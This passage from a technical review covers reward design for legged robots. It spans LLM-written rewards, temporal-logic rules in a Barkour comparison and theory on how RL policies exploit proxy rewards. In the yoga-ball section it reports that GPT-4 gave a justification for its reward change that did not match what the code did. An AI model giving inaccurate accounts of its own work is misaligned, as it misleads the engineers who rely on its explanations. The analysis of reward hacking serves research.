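The average of 1.66 m/s is a better guide to what a new user could expect than 1.83 m/s. The team had to run all 16 sets on the robot to find the best policy. They couldn't choose in simulation because each policy had trained under different physics. The best policy also matched or beat the human-designed one on artificial turf, on pavement, and with socks on the robot's feet.

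The human-designed policy also had a harder task, because it had learned to follow a range of speeds, while DrEureka's policies learned only to run forwards at 2 m/s. When the team trained on the human-designed reward with a fixed target of 2 m/s, the robot made little progress in simulation. This is probably because the tracking formula gives a motionless robot $e^{-16}$, which is practically zero, and a robot at 1 m/s only 0.02. The first factor in GPT-4's reward is 0.14 for a motionless robot and 0.37 at 1 m/s, so early attempts at walking earn some reward. The human design avoids the problem by raising the commanded speed gradually during training. GPT-4's gentler curve made that curriculum unnecessary, an advantage that the hardware speeds don't reflect.

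GPT-4 did badly when it had to choose physics ranges without the workable ones as a guide. Fifteen of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. The team counted these 15 as 0 m/s, so the average of 0.09 m/s implies the remaining policy ran at about 1.4 m/s. Choosing at random within the workable ranges gave 0.98 m/s, which suggests GPT-4's choices helped too.

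The team also tried two standard optimization methods within the workable ranges. Both could learn from tests on the real robot between rounds, but they reached only 1.46 and 1.28 m/s and took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for DrEureka.

### How much of the transfer depends on the reward

Replacing a bad reward with a reasonable one had the largest effect in these tests. Without randomization, the safety instruction raised the real robot's speed from 0 to 1.21 m/s. GPT-4's randomization then added 0.45 m/s. But randomization could also make policies trained with a good reward fail, as 15 did. A reasonable reward seems necessary for sim-to-real transfer, but once the reward is reasonable, the rest of the simulation may matter more.

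The robot maker Menlo came to a similar view with its humanoid, Asimov. Menlo's *Reward Design* reports that reward design was not the main bottleneck, and that the walking policy worked on the robot only after the company made its models of the motors, signal timing and sensor inputs more realistic. This is the company's own account, and it includes no separate measurements of the effects. Menlo also started from a reward structure that other humanoid projects had worked out, so its experience is little evidence of how much harm starting with a bad one would do.

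Some of Menlo's reward terms also depend on knowledge of the hardware. One penalizes foot forces above about 350 newtons to protect the robot from hard landings. Another allows the ankles to deviate less than the knees because the real ankles have a limited range. Menlo advises against rewarding any behaviour that needs sensors, joint ranges or reaction speeds that the robot doesn't have. An accurate model of the motors would not make up for rewarding behaviour the robot can't perform.

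The Go1 quadruped that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained also needed a model of the real motors before transfer worked well. But domain randomization isn't always necessary. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) changed only the randomization, not the reward, and a policy trained with none did well in one real-world test. On inclined ground, a policy trained with varied friction fell in some trials, while one trained with varied slopes crossed inclined planks and grassy hills. How much randomization a robot needs therefore depends partly on where it will walk.

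### A task with no existing reward

Generated rewards should be most useful for tasks that nobody has yet designed a reward for. Ma's team tested this by training a Go1 robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball. GPT-4's final reward had four terms: a bonus for staying above the top of the ball, a bonus for keeping the feet near the top, a penalty for abrupt actions, and a penalty for large actions. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, although a real yoga ball is soft and bouncy.

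In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. A person held it on a level leash that limited how far it could travel but did not support its weight. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges. In their prompt, the engineers suggested a scale for any torque penalty and asked for small penalties in general. They also helped by using an existing neural-network model of the motors in the simulation.

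The team published a log of one reward revision. The first reward gave 1 point for every time step the robot was above the ball and put a weight of 0.1 on smooth actions. After reading the training statistics, GPT-4 doubled the height bonus, made it an exponential function of height, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.5. The average success score during training rose from 116 to 408 time steps on the ball.

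GPT-4 justified the exponential by writing that it would give the reward a smoother gradient. But the formula divides the height above the ball, in metres, by 10 before taking the exponential, so being 30 cm higher increases the bonus by only 3%. Accordingly, the robot received about 2.03 points per time step from the term in the training log, barely more than a constant bonus of 2. The improvement must have come from the new weights or from luck in training. A person reading the code can catch a mistake like this, but GPT-4's explanation alone would have been misleading.

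### A language model that edits an existing reward

A language model can also start from a reward that already partly works. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, which logged over 70 training runs on a simulated quadruped, Claude worked in a programming environment with access to the code, the logs and four graphics cards. A person set broad goals, such as consulting existing code for rough terrain, and Claude chose the changes, started the runs and stopped those that hung.

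Claude copied four reward terms from another codebase and didn't invent any new ones. The four terms covered a diagonal gait, even air time between feet, left-right symmetry, and foot contact when there is no command to move. It then mostly changed one weight at a time and combined the changes that helped.

An agent needs a measure of success separate from the reward. In the log, raising the two tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 increased the total reward from 153 to 174, mostly because the weights were larger, but the speed error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Claude therefore compared runs by speed error, which has the same role as Eureka's success score.

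The effect of a weight also depended on the other weights. The harsh penalties that ruined the policy in round 7 included weights of 10 on height and tilt. The best settings from round 11 on included the same two weights, but with stronger tracking terms and a weaker penalty on contact forces.

The study describes the best result as reproduced five times, but it lists only three runs. One repeat exactly matched the original's total reward (153.4) and speed error (0.263). Runs with different random seeds are unlikely to agree so closely, so the repeats are weak evidence that the setting is robust.

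### Rewards written from a video

Naming a gait in the prompt may not be enough for a language model to write a good reward for it. In *Video2Reward*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked Eureka to make a simulated ANYmal amble like a real dog. The resulting motion was less like a video of that gait than the motion from Eureka's standard prompt, which specifies speeds to follow but no gait.

Video2Reward uses a pose-estimation program to find the animal's joints in each frame of a video, and gives their coordinates to the language model as text. After each round of training, Video2Reward measures how far each of the robot's joints strays from its path in the video, and adds this to the feedback. It uses dynamic time warping, which compares two movements after stretching or compressing them in time. For ambling, the distance from the video was 17.3 with Video2Reward, 34.2 with Eureka, and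 26.4 with a human-written reward.

Video2Reward uses the video to guide the language model but still selects the best reward by velocity error. On that measure, Video2Reward scored 1.003 and Eureka 0.729, on a scale where a sparse baseline scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. Eureka may have done unusually badly in these runs, since figures from Chang and colleagues, who ran it with a newer language model, put it at about 0.999 on the same scale. Zeng and colleagues tested only in simulation.

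*SDS* (Stamatopoulou, Li and Kanoulas, 2024) removed the hand-written success score and tested the trained policies on a real Go1. GPT-4o receives frames from a single video, arranged in a grid with the joints marked. It describes the task and the order of the footfalls, then writes eight reward functions. After training, it receives a similar grid for each simulated robot, along with a plot of when each foot touched the ground. It gives each robot marks out of 10, and the next round starts from the reward function with the highest total.

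SDS produced a trot, a pace, a bound and a hop, using two to six reward terms for each. Five rounds took less than a day on one graphics card. In ten one-minute runs per gait on the real Go1, the footfalls matched the video 100% of the time for three gaits and 96% for the bound, and the robot never fell.

GPT-4o needed both plots of foot contact and frames from simulation to replace the hand-written score. Without the plots, the match dropped to an average of 19%, and without the frames it dropped to 4%. GPT-4o also made mistakes in its descriptions. For the trot, it correctly identified diagonal pairs of legs at one stage, but the final prompt had legs on the same side moving together, which is a pace. The robot learned to trot anyway, perhaps because later comparisons with the video corrected the error.

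SDS needs a clear side view of the animal, and Stamatopoulou and colleagues tested it only on flat ground, with a separate training run for each gait. A follow-up for humanoids, *E-SDS* (2025), also gives the language model statistics about the terrain. Its policies had velocity errors 52% to 83% lower than those of a manually engineered baseline.

Real-robot results for generated reward code, like those of DrEureka and SDS, are still uncommon. MAPL's experiments tested generated code only in simulation, and *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* also tested Text2Reward only in simulation.

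### Writing the motion instead of the reward

In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that a reference motion is far easier to write than a reward, for both people and language models. In their system, a language model writes code for the paths of the trunk and feet. Simple checks reject motions that push joints past their limits or put feet through the floor. PPO then trains a policy to imitate the motion, using the same hand-written imitation reward for every skill.

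The team compared MimicAgent with Eureka on seven skills for the Unitree Go2 and the Go2-W, a version with wheels on its feet. Fifty-seven people watched the simulated robots and rated from 1 to 5 how well each motion matched its description. MimicAgent scored 4.4 for trotting, compared with 2.6 for Eureka, and led by 3.5 points on both a front flip and a side flip. Eureka scored higher on one spinning movement, with 4.3 against 2.6. For bounding, a motion animated by hand scored highest, though all three ratings were low.

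Both methods used about 50 hours of graphics-card time per skill, but Eureka needed 42 times as much text from the language model. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because Nayak and colleagues had to write Eureka's success scores for the new skills themselves. They also trained each Eureka policy for 3,000 rounds and each of their own for 10,000. They argue that longer training would not have helped Eureka, because it can't fix a reward that fails to describe the skill.

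MimicAgent's policies also worked on a real Go2-W. The robot trotted and walked on two legs in a handstand without failing. It succeeded in four of five trials each at skating in a handstand and rolling on its front wheels.

Of 51 generated motions that passed the checks, 47 led to policies that matched their prompts in simulation. The four failures were all flips, jumps or spins on the spot. The hand-written imitation reward was partly responsible, because it mostly compares the feet's positions relative to the body. For these skills, a robot that copied the leg movements without leaving its place would have received 96.5% to 99.3% of the full reward.

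## One robot, six sources of reward: the 2026 Barkour comparison

Comparisons between reward sources often change something else, such as the range of speeds in DrEureka's tests or the length of training in MimicAgent's. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (September 2026), by Merve Atasever and colleagues at the University of Southern California, changed only the reward. It trained every policy on the same simulated quadruped, with the same network, PPO implementation, speed commands and domain randomization.

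The robot is Barkour, a small quadruped that Google DeepMind built to run an obstacle course modelled on dog agility competitions. The rewards came from five sources:

- the hand-written reward that Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023) published with the robot in *Barkour*, which has twelve terms for ordinary walking
- logic rules written by the team
- logic rules proposed by GPT-5.5
- logic rules proposed by Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba
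- reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote using the Text2Reward method.

The sixth entry consists of three specialist policies, for walking, trotting and bounding, and a program that chooses among them based on the commanded speed. It serves as a reference rather than a direct competitor, because every other entry is a single policy.

Text2Reward had done well before this test, though mostly on robot arms. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the simulator. On 13 of 17 arm tasks, policies trained with this code performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. A simulated one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant" also learned six behaviours, such as a backflip and waving a leg, with success rates of 94% to 100%. Those six had no expert reward for comparison, so the researchers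 judged success by watching videos. A person can also watch the trained robot and ask for changes in words. When the ant lay down on its back, one sentence of feedback fixed it. The Barkour study doesn't mention any such feedback.

### A rule over a stretch of time

A trot and a bound differ in the order in which the feet land, but they can look the same at a single instant, with all four feet on the ground or all four in the air. A rule about gait therefore has to cover a stretch of time. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules. A rule can require a condition on measured quantities to hold throughout a time window or at least once within it.

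Suppose the rule is that over the last five time steps, the trunk's tilt was always at most 0.30 radians (about 17 degrees). The margin at each step is the limit minus the tilt:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (rad) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Margin (rad) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

An "always" rule is only as good as its worst moment, so its margin for the whole window is the smallest of the five:

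$$\rho(t) = \min_{k\,\in\,\{t-4,\dots,t\}} \big(0.30 - |\text{tilt}_k|\big) = -0.04$$

The minus sign means the robot broke the rule, and the size shows by how much. An "at least once" rule takes the largest margin instead, here 0.20. The team's walking gait uses a rule of this kind, which requires at least three feet to be on the ground together at some recent moment.

The margin, called robustness in the literature, makes the rule usable as a reward. An untrained robot that reduces its worst tilt from 0.50 to 0.40 radians still breaks the rule, so a yes-or-no reward would not change, but its margin rises from −0.20 to −0.10. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained simulated robots on such margins and found that they learned faster than with hand-made rewards.

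### From several margins to one reward

The Barkour reward sorts the rules into three groups: safety, tracking and gait. Within a group, a soft minimum combines the margins $z_1,\dots,z_K$:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_k z_k\,e^{-\beta z_k}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta z_k}}$$

This is a weighted average in which the worst margins weigh most. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer it comes to the true minimum. The reward at each time step is then

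$$r = w_{\text{safe}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{safe}}) + w_{\text{track}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{track}}) + w_{\text{gait}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{gait}})$$

where $\tanh$ squeezes each group into the range from −1 to 1, so that no group can swamp the others. The team had already used this design with its own rules in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper from July 2026. The weights there lie between 1.0 and 1.3, a much narrower spread than in the legged_gym reward. That version also subtracts a penalty on torque, which the September formula doesn't include.

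Smoothing helps training because the policy gets some credit for improving its margin on any rule, not just the worst one. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) points out that a margin above zero guarantees that the robot kept the rule. The soft minimum loses this guarantee because it is a weighted average of the margins, which can never be lower than the smallest margin but can be higher. With margins of −0.04, 0.10 and 0.10 and $\beta = 10$, the soft minimum is about +0.006, even though the robot broke one of the three rules.

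### Where the numbers come from

The team gave the language models a description of the task and the permitted grammar, and told them to leave every limit blank. It then filled in the limits using 50 recorded runs of each specialist. The limit is a high quantile of the specialist's values, such as the 99th percentile, for an error that should stay small, and a low quantile for a quantity that should stay large, such as the trunk's height. The rules are therefore somewhere between generated reward code and a learned reward model, since a language model writes their form but the numbers come from data.

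The team also uses the recorded runs to reject bad rules. They compute each rule's margin at every moment of the specialists' runs and drop the rule if the median is negative, which means the specialists broke it more than half the time. This test is lenient because a limit fitted to the 99th percentile of some runs will almost always pass on those same runs, so it should mainly catch rules whose conditions clash. It also can't detect a missing rule, or one so loose that any gait satisfies it.

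For the speeds at which the gait should change, the team used the Froude number, which biologists use to compare animals of different sizes:

$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{v^2}{g h}$$

Here $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is leg length. For a leg of 0.41 metres, gait changes at 0.15 and 0.74 correspond to speeds of 0.78 and 1.73 m/s. The team set the boundaries at 0.7 and 1.7 m/s, using a walking trot below 0.7 m/s, a trot between the two speeds and a bound above 1.7 m/s.

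### A forerunner: reward machines

*Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) had already used logic to prescribe gaits, with yes-or-no conditions instead of margins. It described each gait as a reward machine, a small diagram of states with rules for moving between them. The trot's reward machine has two states. The robot leaves the first by lifting only the front left and back right feet, and leaves the second by lifting only the other two. Each transition between states earns a bonus.

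The policy needs information about which state it is in. If all four feet are on the ground, the right pair to lift next depends on which pair was last in the air, and the current sensor readings don't show that. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) gave the policy the state as an extra input. It learned all six gaits in the study faster than versions without that input, including one that received the last 12 time steps instead.

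Their reward is a legged_gym-style sum, multiplied by 1,000 at each move. More moves earn more reward, so the robot gains by stepping as fast as it can. The team therefore added a minimum wait between moves, 0.12 to 0.24 seconds for most gaits, which the operator can change while the robot walks. All six gaits worked on a real Unitree A1 on a concrete path, a result that has not yet been matched with the Barkour rules. Two of the gaits were new, so no motion clips of them could have existed.

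### No prescribed gait

Atasever's team tested nine forward speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, with 20 ten-second runs at each. The robot survives a run if it doesn't fall, and succeeds if its average speed after the first second is within 15% of the commanded speed. In the first experiment, the rewards included no terms for gait. The table gives the cost of transport. Except where marked, the robot survived and succeeded in every run.

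| Speed (m/s) | Hand-written | GPT-5.5 rules | Qwen 3.6 rules | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 1.6 | 1.40 | 0.95 | fell every time | 0.87 |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 0.94 | fell every time | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.40 (5% success) | 0.95 | fell every time | 1.07 |
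| 2.1 | 1.40 (0% success) | 0.97 | fell every time | 1.14 |

The generated code was the most efficient up to 1.6 m/s, and the GPT-5.5 rules were the most efficient at higher speeds. The policy trained with the hand-written reward never fell, but it failed to track the commanded speed at 2.0 m/s. A successful run requires a speed of at least 1.615 m/s when the command is 1.9 m/s and at least 1.70 m/s when it is 2.0 m/s. This policy passed every run at 1.9 m/s and one in 20 at 2.0 m/s, so it was probably running at a little under 1.7 m/s at both commands.

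This limit applies to one particular reward, which Caluwaerts and colleagues designed for walking at up to 1.5 m/s. For the jumping specialist, they wrote a different one that rewards forward speed, and the real robot bounded at 2.3 m/s with it.

### Perfect scores and a bouncing robot

The generated code and the GPT-5.5 rules clearly scored best on these numbers, but the videos show that both policies had learned a bound-like gait and used it at every speed. Every run counted as a success, even though at 0.3 m/s, a slow stroll, the legs kept moving at a high rate and the body bounced up and down.

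None of the measures could detect the bouncing. The robot stayed up, and averaging its forward speed over nine seconds removes any surging back and forth. Energy use had exposed the vibrating A1 in Escontrela's experiment, but here the generated-code policy had a cost of transport of 0.91 at 0.3 m/s, about the same as the walking specialist's 0.92. Measuring vertical speed, which the hand-written Barkour reward penalizes, would presumably have revealed the bouncing.

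Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. They deliberately did not specify a gait, but they call the resulting one unnatural and undesirable. A person giving Text2Reward its usual feedback would probably have objected after the first video.

### A prescribed gait for each speed

In the second experiment, the rules and prompts specified a walking trot, a trot and a bound in the three speed ranges. The team wrote its own rules only for this experiment, and the hand-written reward appears only in the first. The entries again give the cost of transport, with a note where the gait or the run went wrong.

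| Speed (m/s) | Specialists | Human rules | GPT-5.5 rules | Qwen 3.6 rules | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (walk) | 0.92 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.97, wrong gait | 1.10 |
| 0.5 (walk) | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.42, wrong gait | 0.82 |
| 0.7 (walk) | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.22, wrong gait | 0.83 |
| 1.0 (trot) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.18, wrong gait | 1.04, wrong gait |
| 1.3 (trot) | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.10, wrong gait | 1.01, wrong gait |
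| 1.6 (trot) | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.26, partly right | 1.09 | 0.98, wrong gait |
| 1.9 (bound) | missed speed | 1.10 | missed speed | 1.15 | fell every time |
| 2.0 (bound) | missed speed | 1.10 | missed speed | 1.19 | fell every time |
| 2.1 (bound) | missed speed | 1.10 | missed speed | 1.22 | fell every time |

Only the human-written rules produced the right speed and the right gait throughout. But at the low speed of 0.3 m/s, the robot trained with them used 2.3 times as much energy per metre as the walking specialist, with the same nominal gait. Rules about which feet are on the ground evidently do not ensure an efficient walk.

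Prescribing gaits helped some sources and hurt others. Without prescribed gaits, the Qwen 3.6 policy fell at 1.6 m/s and above. With them, it ran at every speed, but used the wrong gait at five of the nine. GPT-5.5's rules got the slower gaits right but failed at the speeds where they had succeeded without prescribed gaits. The generated code did worst at high speed, falling in all 60 runs at 1.9 m/s and above. Code from the same method had passed every run when no gait was prescribed, so the failure came from something about asking for three gaits in one reward rather than a general weakness of generated code at high speed. The study doesn't establish what that something was.

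### How much of the benefit came from looking back in time

Atasever and colleagues suggest that rules give a better signal at high speed than code that looks only at the current moment, but their own test of window length makes this doubtful. For each language model, they tried windows reaching back 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 time steps and kept the best. With Qwen 3.6's gait rules, success was 100% for a window of 1, 78% for 5, and 28% for 30. The results in the table must therefore come from the shortest window, which holds just two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart. That reward uses almost no history, so a long view of the past can't explain how this policy stayed upright at 2.1 m/s.

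The short window may also explain the wrong gaits. In the July paper, which tested the human-written rules, every window length gave a success rate above 95%, but only windows of 10 steps or more reliably produced the intended gaits. Window length seems to affect the gait but hardly the speed.

The tilt example shows a drawback of long windows. The bad reading at step 4 keeps the margin at −0.04 or below until step 9, however well the robot recovers. With a window of 30 steps, one stumble lowers the reward for 0.6 seconds. July's discount factor was 0.955, so a reward 30 steps away counts for only a quarter of an immediate one, and the policy has little incentive to recover. That policy also received only 15 steps of sensor history, so the reward could depend on a stumble that was no longer in the policy's input. DeFazio's team avoided this problem by including the state of the reward machine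 in the input.

Switching gaits was harder than holding one. The human-rules policy changed between walking and trotting in 95% to 100% of July's trials. With a window of 10, it went from a trot to a bound in 50% to 90% of trials, but back to a trot in at most 10%. With a window of 20, it went from a trot to a bound in at most 30% of trials, and back in 85% to 100%. No single window made both changes reliable, and the steady-speed tests in the tables don't show this problem.

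### How far to trust the ranking

The study rightly changes only the reward, but it reports no repeated training runs. Its 20 runs per speed all test one trained policy, and most success rates are 0% or 100%, with almost no spread in energy use. These runs give little indication of what would happen if someone trained again from a different random start or asked the same language model for another set of rules. The human-written rules succeeded in 70% of runs at 2.1 m/s in July and 100% in September, which gives some idea of how much results can vary. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that GPT-5.5 writes better rules without gaits and Qwen 3.6 writes better ones with them.

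Repeating the runs would probably have been practical. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a set of training tasks for the same simulator, reports about 386,000 steps a second for Barkour on one graphics card. At that rate, July's 400 million steps would take about 17 minutes, plus the time needed to compute the rules. The language models' rule-based rewards also had a tuning advantage, because each got five tries at the window length, while the study describes no similar search for the generated code.

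The top speeds are a weaker test than they appear. Training commands stopped at 1.9 m/s, so 2.0 and 2.1 m/s were new to every policy, but the 15% tolerance lets a robot pass at 2.1 m/s by running at 1.785 m/s, well within the training range. The specialists' failure also needs careful interpretation, because the team could get reliable bounding only for commands between 1.5 and 1.8 m/s. The reference was therefore weak at the speeds where the other methods differ most. The human-rules policy does seem to have run faster than the specialist that supplied its limits, which it might not have done by copying the specialist's movements.

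People who knew what they hoped to see judged gait match by eye, using three grades. The simulator records every foot contact, and the rules already compute quantities such as the share of time that diagonal legs are on the ground together. The paper could have reported these quantities without extra work, so that readers could see how far a "wrong gait" was from the intended one.

All the Barkour results come from simulation, and all but a few trials in July were on flat ground. In those trials, the human-rules policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts down a 5-degree slope, 9 of 20 up it, and 4 of 20 up shallow stairs. It hadn't trained on slopes or stairs, which a real robot meets constantly.

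The rules also depend on the kind of reward they are meant to replace. Their limits come from the three specialists, which the team trained by revising the hand-written Barkour reward and raising the speed in stages. An engineer who wants rules for a new robot would first have to make it walk, trot and bound some other way, or guess the limits.

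## How policies exploit written and learned rewards

Two of the Barkour policies bounced at a slow walking speed and still passed every test, because neither their rewards nor the tests penalized bouncing. Adding a penalty for bouncing is the obvious remedy, but a theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that, under fairly general conditions, such patches can't make a reward completely safe. Unless the reward ranks all behaviours as its designer would, some change to the policy will raise the score but make the behaviour worse.

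### When a reward is safe to optimize

Call the reward that training uses the proxy, and let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the proxy and under the reward its designer really has in mind. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

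Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but isn't. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse's team gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner, under a proxy reward that counts only the attic and bedroom. Among the eight possible cleaning plans, the proxy never scores a worse plan above a better one. But if the robot can also act at random, it can. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner, while cleaning the attic and bedroom, each with a 75% chance, averages 1.5 on the proxy and is worth an average of only 1.5 to the owner.

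The main theorem generalizes this. If a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

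For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, some simpler or otherwise different proxy is unhackable. Eureka's success score, for instance, ranks at most 80 finished policies, so it could leave out details without misranking any two of them. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular score achieves this. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

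The theorem also does not show how much harm a bad pair does or whether training will ever find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* gives a more practical definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy worse than the base policy.

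### Missing terms and wrong prices

Hand-written rewards usually fail because a term is missing or pays the wrong amount. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes both in a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. Its tracking term had the same shape as legged_gym's, and the robot crept forwards whenever the command was to stand still. If drifting at speed $v$ brings any side benefit, such as easier balance, the robot effectively maximizes

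$$e^{-v^2/0.25} + c\,v$$

where $c$ is the benefit per m/s. The tracking term is flat at $v = 0$, so a small drift costs almost nothing and any positive $c$ makes some drift worthwhile. With $c = 0.5$, the best speed is about 0.06 m/s. Bora added a penalty of $1.5\,|v|$ that applied only when the command was zero. Because this penalty rises steeply from the start, it reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

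Bora had dropped the penalty on waist rotation for rough terrain because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. Without the penalty, the robot's waist was twisted to its 45-degree limit at every time step. Bora fixed this by commanding a waist angle and rewarding the robot for matching it.

Several quadruped studies report similar gaps. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), a robot could get the full rewards for smoothness and for keeping its feet planted by standing still, so the reward function also includes a term for starting to swing a leg. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) addresses the problem of a robot avoiding penalties by not jumping. It multiplies the positive reward by a factor that shrinks as penalties grow, so that penalties can never outweigh the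 reward for the task. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained an early Go1 policy that made the robot scrape its calves along the ground when walking backwards, which they fixed by penalizing thigh and calf contact.

### What comparisons can't separate

A learned reward model can fail even when it fits its data perfectly. Suppose people prefer faster walking, but in the clips they compare, the faster robot always holds its body higher too. The table shows three reward models, with speed $v$ in m/s and height $h$ in centimetres.

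| Behaviour | Speed | Height | Speed only: $2v$ | Height only: $0.5(h-26)$ | Both: $v+0.25(h-26)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow clip | 0.5 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium clip | 1.0 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast clip | 1.5 | 32 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow but tall, not in any clip | 0.5 | 36 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

All three models give the clips the same scores, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same preferences for each (for example, an 88% chance of preferring the fast clip to the slow one). More comparisons of these clips would not distinguish the models.

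Which model training produces then depends on incidental choices. With a linear model and the usual penalty on large weights, scaling both inputs to the same spread produces the last model, which splits the credit equally. If the inputs are unscaled, height gets 94% of the credit when it is measured in centimetres, but speed gets over 99% when height is measured in metres.

Under the equal split, standing 4 cm taller earns as much reward as walking 1 m/s faster. If straightening the legs takes less effort, the policy will straighten them and stay slow. Ruling this out requires comparing a slow, tall robot with a fast, low one.

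In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied this failure, which they call reward misidentification. The model predicts preferences accurately on new clips from the same source, but a policy trained on it does badly. For each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, a script used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of clips.

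| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun because faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the clips. The feeding arm moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most clips the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth. Each learned reward scored its failed policy higher than a good one, so policy training didn't cause the failures.

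The test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, is closer to walking. A policy trained on the true reward scored 3,447. Policies trained on learned rewards scored 1,627 after 780 comparisons, 2,968 after 7,140, and 1,237 after 52,326, although the last reward model was 99.7% accurate. Misidentification probably didn't cause the final drop, because that model gave a much higher reward to the policy trained on the true reward than to the policy trained on the learned one.

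Leaving relevant inputs out of a reward model can do more harm than including misleading ones. In the feeding task, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model had no information about the food. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. DAPPER's reward model has at most six inputs, so it could have the same problem.

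### Returns that fall under harder optimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. In the familiar curve, true reward rises with the proxy, then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that with an imperfect proxy, true reward can also rise throughout or fall from the start.

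A standard formula shows how the curve can arise. If training maximizes a reward $R$ but charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$, the best policy produces each behaviour $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker charge and harder optimization. Suppose a starting policy stumbles 70% of the time, walks fast 15% of the time, and walks slowly with a tall body 15% of the time. A flawed reward model scores these 0, 2.0 and 2.2.

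| $\beta$ | Stumbles | Fast walk | Slow, tall walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 39% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

At first, both kinds of walking replace stumbling, so the share of fast walks rises. Once the stumbling is gone, the small error in the scores makes fast walking rare.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the early part of this process on a robot arm. The arm had to open the middle of three drawers, and a learned model called Robometer scored it from camera images. In simulation, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin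 of error. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

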